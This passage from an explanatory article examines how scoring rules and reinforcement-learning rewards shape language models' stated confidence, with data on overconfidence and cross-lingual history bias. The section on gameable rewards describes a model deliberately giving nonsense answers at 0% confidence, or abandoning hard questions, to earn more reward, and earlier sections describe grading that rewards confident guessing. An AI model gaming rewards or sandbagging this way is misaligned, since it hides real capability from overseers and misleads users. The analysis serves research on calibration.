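$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Both sides expand to $q^2 - 2pq + p$. Only the term $(q-p)^2$ depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $q = p$. If $p$ is 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. The remaining $p(1-p)$ is the penalty for not knowing the answer, and no choice of confidence removes it.

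The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the confidence $q$ and the outcome, its expected value at $p = 0.7$ would be $0.7 - 0.4q$, which keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1. A model trained on that penalty would report full confidence whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The expected penalty changes with $q$ at the rate

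$$-\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is negative below $q = p$, zero at $q = p$ and positive above it. Honesty is again the best policy, but confident errors cost far more. A wrong answer can never cost more than 1 under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score it costs 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, and the penalty has no upper limit.

This matters most at the top of the scale, for the claims that the proposal would count as facts. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time but states 99.9%. The exaggeration adds about 0.00008 to its expected Brier penalty and about 0.014 to its logarithmic one, roughly 170 times as much. (For a model that is right 70% of the time but states 90%, the increases are 0.04 and 0.15.) Both expected penalties are lowest when the model states its true accuracy, but near certainty the Brier score gives training only a very weak signal to correct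 exaggeration.

### What text prediction calibrates

Text prediction already uses a logarithmic score. At each step, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model therefore does best by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs. If 60% of sentences beginning "The Second World War ended on" continue with 2 September and 25% with 15 August, the ideal predictor would give those dates probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25.

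Ordinary training should come close to this, according to a short argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination. Suppose the responses to which a model gives a probability above some cut-off receive 80% of its total probability but make up only 70% of the text. Shrinking all their probabilities by the same small factor, and raising the others to compensate, would lower the penalty. Training tends to find improvements this simple, so the gap between the two totals should end up small. The argument covers one cut-off at a time, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

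*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the theory from particular wordings to meanings, so that all the ways of writing a date count as one answer. According to the extended theory, a base model will be calibrated over meanings when it can easily predict, before it starts writing, how often its answer would have each meaning. This implies that calibration should break down if the model reasons at length before answering, presumably because the answer then depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Calibration should also break down after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn more reward. The paper reports experiments that agree with both predictions.

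None of this makes a base model calibrated about history. It is trained to match how often claims appear in text, so if 99% of the passages that state Genghis Khan's birth year give 1162, more training on them only brings the model's probability for 1162 closer to 99%.

### Why rare facts produce errors

A base model will make some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks, writing a valid response and recognising one. In the recognition task, half the examples are valid responses and half are random errors, and the model counts a response as valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The result is:

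$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when recognising} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid responses and $\delta$ is the gap between the model's probabilities and the text at that cut-off.

For example, a birthday that never appears in the training text has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It therefore misclassifies all the valid examples, which are half of the total, and its error rate at recognition is 0.5. With the gap $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives an error rate for writing of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

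The researchers use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how common such gaps are. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, but they indicate how many others never appeared.

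The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from that 20%. For birthdays it reads:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of once-seen facts and $N$ is the number of training examples. It holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million examples and no calibration gap, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18%. With one million examples it guarantees only about 8%.

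Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a narrower version of the theorem in 2023. It covered the same kind of arbitrary fact but, according to OpenAI's 2025 preprint, left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". The newer theorem still assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is truer of birthdays than of most historical facts. It also gives only a minimum error rate. Scholarly references usually appear in several places, so few should occur only once in the training data, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models may be poor at storing such material.

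The paper's statement that a model which doesn't hallucinate should be "poorly calibrated" refers to calibration to the training text, so the theorem doesn't prove that calibrated confidence is impossible. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be terrible at predicting what people write. The birthday model above gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is exactly right, but it is wrong almost every time because it picks one date and asserts it. OpenAI argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It could also give a date and say that it is a guess.

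### Why grading rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to hold claims with calibrated confidence, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p$, so even guessing someone's birthday at random, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Developers use such scores to choose among models, which favours models that guess.

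The researchers propose charging for errors. Suppose the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer is:

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score of answering at the thresholds the researchers used.

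| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often will score better under some penalties and one that abstains rarely will score better under others, but neither can adjust to the one in use. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well under all of them by changing when it abstains.

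An experiment on SimpleQA tested the effect of announcing a penalty for wrong answers on four leading models. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this consistency check lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, although the model made fewer errors, so a developer looking at accuracy would have rejected the change. When the question announced a one-point penalty, the same check raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. Announcing the penalty was not enough by itself. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

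### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A threshold yields only an answer or a refusal. To get a number, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

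where $c$ is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The correctness term is necessary because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. But it isn't obvious that adding it is enough. A model might still gain by choosing an easy-to-judge wrong answer over a plausible but uncertain one.

Damani and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. Both parts follow from the Brier calculation above, since the expected reward is:

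$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Honest confidence removes the last term and leaves $p^2$, which grows with $p$. In the previous section's invented example, "2 September 1945" had a probability of about 0.59 and "15 August 1945" about 0.25. With honest confidence, they are worth about 0.35 and 0.06, so the model should answer 2 September and state 59% confidence.

This reward turns out to be the threshold penalty in another form, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, showed. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test can pay $t$ points for abstaining instead of charging for errors, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The incentives are the same. Now let the model state a confidence $q$, count it as answering at every threshold up to $q$ and as abstaining above it, and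 average the points over all thresholds:

$$\int_0^q c\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = cq + \frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives $2cq - q^2$, which equals the RLCR reward, $c - (q-c)^2$, because $c$ is either 0 or 1. Training with this reward therefore amounts to testing the model at every threshold with equal weight. A developer who cares mostly about very confident claims could put more weight on thresholds near 1, which would give a different proper score.

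### Which rewards a model can game

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic one breaks the second part of the theorem. Take a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and honestly states 50%, its expected reward is:

$$0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 = 0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$$

If the model writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, it gets no points for correctness and no penalty for its confidence, for a total of 0. This deliberately wrong answer scores higher than the honest one. With the Brier score, the honest answer would get 0.25 and score higher than the nonsense.

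Damani and colleagues trace the problem to whether the penalty has an upper limit. The Brier penalty for a right answer can't exceed 1, so a correctness reward of 1 always offsets it, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence in a right answer approaches zero, so no fixed reward is always enough. A larger reward does shrink the problem. By the same arithmetic, if a correct answer earned 10 points instead of 1, nonsense would score higher than the model's best answer only when that answer had less than about a 0.01% chance of being right.

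Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out exactly which rewards are open to this kind of gaming. They let the reward for a right answer be any smooth function $f(q)$ of the stated confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer another function $g(q)$. A scheme is safe if it meets three conditions:

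- The two functions fit together as a proper score, which requires $f'(q)/(q-1) = g'(q)/q$ at every confidence.
- Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
- As the stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The logarithmic reward fails the last condition. Under a proper score, a small increase in the chance of being right changes the honest model's expected reward at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. If it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere, so becoming more accurate never lowers the model's expected reward.

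This shows that a bounded penalty is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent gaming. Doubling the weight on the Brier penalty keeps it bounded but opens the scheme to gaming, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Preventing this would require doubling the correctness reward too. Tan and colleagues describe a safe scheme whose penalty for confident errors has no limit. It gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The table compares the expected reward for answering honestly under three schemes. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0 in all of them.

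| Chance that the best answer is right | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus double Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |

A nonsense answer scores higher whenever the number is negative. This happens when the chance of being right is below 50% with the doubled Brier penalty, or below about 65% with the logarithmic penalty.

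Calibration measures would not detect a model that did this, because it would state 0% confidence in its nonsense answers and be wrong every time, which is perfect calibration. The damage would appear in its accuracy, unless the model gave up on only the harder questions and improved enough on the others to compensate. For stored claims, it might stop trying to recall obscure dates that it could have got right a third of the time.

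Developers can also fix the logarithmic score by keeping stated confidence away from the extremes. Tan and colleagues give a version that is safe if confidence stays between about 0.5% and 99.5%. But a model limited to 99.5% could not state higher confidence in the claims that deserve 99.9%, which is where the logarithmic score had its advantage.

Safe schemes can still push imperfect models in different directions. When the truth is 70%, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.04. Under the safe scheme with the unlimited penalty, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, and stating 50% lowers it by about 0.05. A model that reached the ideal policy would state 70% under either scheme, but one that falls short, because it is small or training goes badly, should lean towards the mistake that loses less reward. The theorems describe the best possible policy,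 and experiments are needed to show whether training finds it.

### Confidence as a forecast of the answer key

In all these results, "right" means the answer matches the key. The probability $p$ in the RLCR theorem is the probability of a match, so the reward trains the model to predict the key. If the keys for a large set of similar questions give the date of a signed surrender 80% of the time, a model that can't tell the questions apart should give the signing date and state 80% confidence. If the training set repeats the question about the Second World War and the key is always 2 September, the reward is highest when the model gives that date with 100% confidence. Neither percentage depends on how many dates a historian would accept.

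Similarly, if an answer key lists only 1162 for Genghis Khan's disputed birth year, it rewards a model for being certain of that date. The theory isn't meant to cover such cases. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers, and OpenAI's preprint explicitly excludes errors that depend on what the person asking had in mind.

Faulty marking has a predictable effect. If the marking accepts a share $r$ of the right answers and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, the reward is highest when the stated confidence is:

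$$q = pr + (1-p)a$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic marking, reports that rule-based programs accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. If the marking accepted half of the right answers and no wrong ones, a model that was 90% likely to be right should state 45% confidence to match the marks, which would badly understate its chance of being right.

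A small experiment suggests that this is a practical problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), two models answered trivia and other factual questions and stated their confidence. The researchers then adjusted the confidence numbers to fit marks based on exact matches with the answer key. The adjusted numbers were better than the originals by those marks, but worse when people judged 141 of the same answers. With a cut-off at 50% confidence, the adjustment led to the rejection of about 28 more right answers per 100 and only about 3 more wrong ones. A further test on 144 answers found a smaller difference in the same direction.

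Some errors in a test do affect a model's confidence. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports on a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and suggests that faulty wording in the original questions had lowered models' confidence. Low confidence could therefore help people find bad questions. High confidence in an answer that the key marks wrong can also help. In the trivia study, the researchers found the wrong total of Grand Slam titles because they checked every apparent error by hand.

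Both signals depend on the model's answer differing from the answer key. Suppose a wrong date has spread through most of the training text, and the key's writer copied it from the same sources. The model's wrong date is marked correct, and the reward pushes its confidence towards 100%. If 2 of 100 dates are wrong in this way and the model gives all 100 with full confidence, its ECE and Brier score are both 0, although only 98 of the dates are true. A better scoring rule would not help, because it would use the same key. Someone would have to correct the key from the original records.

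## How released models do on ordinary facts and on disputed history

### Confidence on questions of known difficulty

An answer key can't show how confident a model should have been in any one answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, got round this with LifeEval, a set of 808 questions about how long people live. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables then give the actual probability:

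$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

$k$ is the guess and $r$ is the permitted error in years. $S_i$ is the chance that a person of that sex and starting age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Each product is the chance of dying at exactly age $i$, and the sum covers all the ages that would make the guess right. A sensible guess for a man who has reached 80 is very likely to be right to within 20 years, while a guess for a man of 25 that must be right to within a year will probably fail.

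Someone who always made the best possible guess would be right 56.8% of the time. Ten of the 11 models came within four points of that, so they knew the subject about equally well, but they stated very different levels of confidence. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average chance of being right | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
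| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

The top three in the table are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The study's five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for its six chat models. Their confidence also followed the difficulty of the questions much more closely. The average correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Haiku's confidence hardly changed between the easiest questions and the hardest. Some models' training data may have included the life tables, but memorizing the tables should have made their stated confidence more accurate.

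Averaged over all the models, stated confidence was 34.2% when the guess had to be within one year, but the actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With 20 years allowed, stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 points, while confidence rose by 46. When confidence changes only about half as much as accuracy, it tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists described this hard-easy effect in people in the 1970s.

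Even a calibrated model can show this effect. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a test's questions and a 50% chance on the other half, but can't distinguish the two halves. It should state 70% confidence in every answer, which would make it calibrated across the whole test. Anyone who later sorted the questions by difficulty would still find it 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half. This explanation is weaker for LifeEval, because each question states the person's age and the permitted error, which indicate how hard the question is.

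Michael and colleagues registered their plan before running the study, though they later changed it to score against the life tables. They also gave the models five older sets of questions. Across all six sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. That gap depends heavily on the mix of questions, so a developer could make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by choosing the test. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law-school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging supplied answers, about half of which were false. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest Llama were underconfident.

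The researchers left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of five. The proposal to treat facts as very confident opinions requires a model to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, which it can't do if it rounds to multiples of five.

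*Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 12 models from 2024 and 2025 and found 11 of them overconfident on its standard tasks. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 10 points for the GPT and Gemini models and by 41 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The Claude model was underconfident by 2.5 points. The study also asked models how much effort a task would need and derived an expected success rate from their replies. On a harder set of tasks, that estimate shifted towards overconfidence for all 12 models, which fits the hard-easy effect.

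### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known result on post-training and calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model's answer probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. Many later papers cite this as a general fact about assistants, although it covers one model, one kind of question and one way of measuring confidence.

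A more recent paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), similarly found that post-trained models got more questions right but were worse calibrated than the base models. It tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families in three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same prompt, and the post-trained model with the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. This separates the effect of the training from the effect of the chat format. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each, so the researchers could read the model's probability for every option directly.

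That result is about answer probability, and stated confidence can behave differently. For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, while answer probabilities tended to be higher. They warn that having the models reason in writing before answering complicates the comparison. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", the probability of the token "C" is close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was.

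Post-training could plausibly raise stated confidence too, because developers often train assistants on human ratings of their replies. If raters prefer assured answers, the model will learn to sound assured. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. Outside researchers can compare a base model with its assistant only when the developer releases both, so what they know about the effect of post-training on the leading closed models depends largely on what the developers publish.

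### Wrong answers and declined ones

Tests of factual recall have begun to count wrong answers separately from declined ones, because grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and declining leaves the score unchanged. The total is given as a percentage of the number of questions, so it lies between −100 and 100. This is the penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence threshold of 50%.

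When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In October 2026 the company released a harder version without the questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. On 1 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models did about equally well on the public and private questions, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorised the public ones.

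The scores hide a large difference in how readily the models answer. Fable got 68% of the questions right, more than any other model. Since its score was 46, it must have got about 22% wrong, which leaves about 10% that it declined or answered only in part. For Carbon, Artificial Analysis gives a hallucination rate of 11%, defined as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right. If $c$ is the share it did get right, then:

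$$c - 0.11(1-c) = 0.54$$

This gives a $c$ of about 0.59, so Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. When the models committed to an answer, Carbon was right about 93% of the time and Fable about 76%.

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The table shows what each model would score under other penalties if its answers stayed the same.

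| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

These figures are approximate, and both models might decline more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty. Fable may be able to identify which of its answers are doubtful. If it also stated a well-calibrated confidence for each answer, a user could discard the weak ones and still benefit from its wider knowledge. The test doesn't record confidence, so it doesn't show whether Fable could do this.

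Press coverage has confused the overall score with the hallucination rate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its overall score. By Artificial Analysis's measure, that was another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4%. Argon wasn't among the top three overall, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right. The article also took Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recall, though about 37 of the 46 points Carbon missed came from questions that it declined or answered only in part. The score combines knowledge and reliability, so a model that declines questions it can't answer can still have a middling score.

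Chatbots in everyday use also make errors about facts that are not obscure. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, the chatbots were mostly right and resisted well-known false claims. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots sometimes answered 2025, the year the women's team won the European Championship, and sometimes 2022.

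A chatbot that changes its answer from day to day has low output consistency on these well-documented facts, but a user who asks only once can't see that. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the real problem was that right, outdated and premature answers all came in the same confident tone. At least one error came from a calculation rather than from memory. Gemini worked out how many migrants had crossed to Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026 by subtracting July's arrivals from a running total. The total went up to 1 August, so its figure of 12,210 wrongly included that day's arrivals.

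### How quickly findings go out of date

Results about language models can expire within months, which matters here because research on this subject still relies on tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They used the original set-up for each finding and fitted a trend line to the results to estimate the strength of the effect on 30 September 2026. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains.

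By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. One expired finding was that models often invent references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented references. Another expired finding was that models tend to abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it. The finding that they hallucinate in specialised subjects had only weakened.

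Queen and Zou published the study on their own website on 2 November 2026. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, notes that the study hadn't been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, answered that sort of worry by saying that months of review might have made the results stale. A trend line can also class a finding as expired when some models still show the effect strongly, and people still use old models. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher quoted by UA.News, said that invented references in scientific papers had increased since 2023, probably because more people were using language models, including older ones.

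It is hard to predict whether overconfidence will fade in the same way. Most of the findings that expired were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while most that persisted were about preferences and judgement. Overconfidence could be either kind. If it comes from a poor sense of what the model knows, better models should lose it, and the reasoning models' results on LifeEval support that view. If it comes from training on the judgements of people who like confident answers, greater ability won't remove it. Large models in *Beyond Confidence* still had gaps of about 10 points, so ability had not removed overconfidence from all of them.

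One of the findings that became stronger is that models choose random numbers unevenly, with newer models picking a few numbers even more often than older ones did. This could matter for measuring confidence, because output consistency is useful only if a model's answers vary when it is unsure. Choosing a random number is a different task from recalling a date, but if recall follows the same trend, repeated questions will reveal less about a newer model's uncertainty than they did about an older one's.

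### Who invented the radio?

On disputed history, researchers have mostly looked at which account a model gives. The largest recent audit, *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers 21 inventions and discoveries for which different nations have competing claims, such as the radio, which Italians credit to Guglielmo Marconi and Russians to Alexander Popov. The researchers wrote 1,380 questions in 12 languages, some open ("Who invented the radio?") and others offering two names. In June 2026 they put each question to 11 models five times, and they were able to classify 75,896 of the expected 75,900 answers.

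Models seldom presented a disputed invention as settled. They treated the credit as open in 60.5% of answers, named a main claimant but also mentioned a rival or acknowledged a dispute in 34.9%, and gave one name as plain fact in 4.6%. The 4.6% figure is more reliable than the split between the other two categories, because the two language models that classified the answers agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer acknowledged any rival or dispute, but only 79% of the time when they used all three categories. No person checked a sample of the classifications, and Guey and colleagues call such a check the most important next step.

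The single-name answers were concentrated in a few disputes. For insulin, models gave one name as settled in 23.6% of answers, usually leaving out the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, whose claim competes with that of the Canadian Frederick Banting. The rate was 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket and 10.0% for the aeroplane, but only 0.8% for the radio and zero for calculus. Models gave a single name in 11.2% of answers to open questions and 3.1% of answers to questions that offered two names, so users who have never heard of the rival are the most likely to get an answer that leaves the rival out.

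The language of the question strongly affected whom the models mentioned. The table lists some of the claimants and the language the researchers associated with each claim.

| Claimant | Language | Mentioned when asked in that language | Mentioned in the other 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
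| Philipp Reis (telephone) | German | 65% | 51% |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |
| Isaac Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% |

A statistical model that adjusted for answer length, question wording and the claimants' prominence gave an overall odds ratio of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). This means the odds of a claimant being mentioned, which are the chance of a mention divided by the chance of no mention, were multiplied by 1.80. That would raise a claimant from 50% of answers to about 64%, or from 90% to about 94%, so Popov's gain of 37 points is far above the average. The ratio was 3.01 for open questions alone, presumably because a question that names Popov prompts the model to mention him in any language.

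The most likely cause of the effect is that writers in different languages credit different people, and a model learns those associations along with the language, though nobody has yet compared these results with the training text. Claimants with more statues, stamps and museums gained more in their own language. But Choe gained 11 points in Korean although the researchers found no official commemoration of him, and the size of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language explained very little. Longer answers do not explain the effect, since answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the others. Differences in how often models classify or spell a foreign script correctly do not fully explain it either, because it also appears among claimants whose names look the same in every language of the study.

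Answers about who invented the radio show why acknowledging a dispute may not be enough. Models mentioned a rival or said that the credit was disputed in 99.2% of these answers, but in languages other than Russian they left Popov out about half the time. A reader could learn that the credit is disputed and might never hear of one of the two leading candidates. If a model divided its probability among only the claimants it had listed, it would assign none to Popov when it had left him out.

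Some variation between languages may be reasonable. "Who invented the radio?" could refer to the first demonstration, the first patent or the first working system, so it is ambiguous in much the same way as "When did the Second World War end?" The language of a question is evidence about what the person has in mind, just as mentioning Britain or Japan is in a question about the war. Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user may be well served by an answer that includes Popov. But the user can't tell that the same question in English would have brought a different answer. And language shouldn't affect the model's confidence in unambiguous claims, such as the date Popov demonstrated his receiver.

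The percentages in the table show how often the models mentioned each person, which is little guide to how confident they were. A model that names only Banting might be 99% confident that he deserves the credit, or it might be 60% confident and have given only its most likely answer. The researchers didn't ask the models how sure they were. Each model answered each question five times, and the published results pool those repeats, but someone could use the stored answers to measure how consistently a model named the same person.

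### Forced answers about Romanian history

In a smaller study, *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. One was that Transylvania had a predominantly Romanian population in 1918. The models first answered yes or no, then rated their agreement, rather than their confidence, from 1 to 10, and finally wrote an essay on whether the statement was accurate.

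Cocu and colleagues ran the questions four times with the same settings. A model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. Some models also answered yes to a statement and then gave it a low rating. They conclude that models are unreliable on sensitive historical debates because the models lack stable certainty about them.

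That conclusion is too quick. The prompt told the models to answer with a single word and never to say "it depends", so a model with doubts could express them only by changing its answer between runs. If a model says yes with probability $p$ each time, the chance that four answers agree is:

$$p^4 + (1-p)^4$$

This is 0.75 when $p$ is about 0.93. A model that favoured one answer 93% of the time on every statement would therefore produce the English result, and so would a model that was certain about some statements and divided on others. On a question that divides historians, variation between runs may fairly reflect the evidence. A model that always said yes would look more stable but could be much worse calibrated.

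Differences between languages are harder to excuse, because translating a claim doesn't change the evidence for it. The population of Transylvania in 1918 is a census-like fact, but answers about it in Hungarian agreed with the overall consensus only 38% of the time. A model with a single degree of confidence in a claim would give about the same distribution of answers in each language.

We can't tell from the ratings of 1 to 10 how confident the models were. The scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so a 7 might express moderate confidence that a statement is true, or certainty that it is mostly true. Several of the statements also mix fact with judgement. One is that the Treaty of Trianon, which gave Transylvania to Romania in 1920, was a historical injustice to the Hungarians. Calibration can't test a judgement like that, just as it can't test a matter of taste.

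### When balance is a mistake

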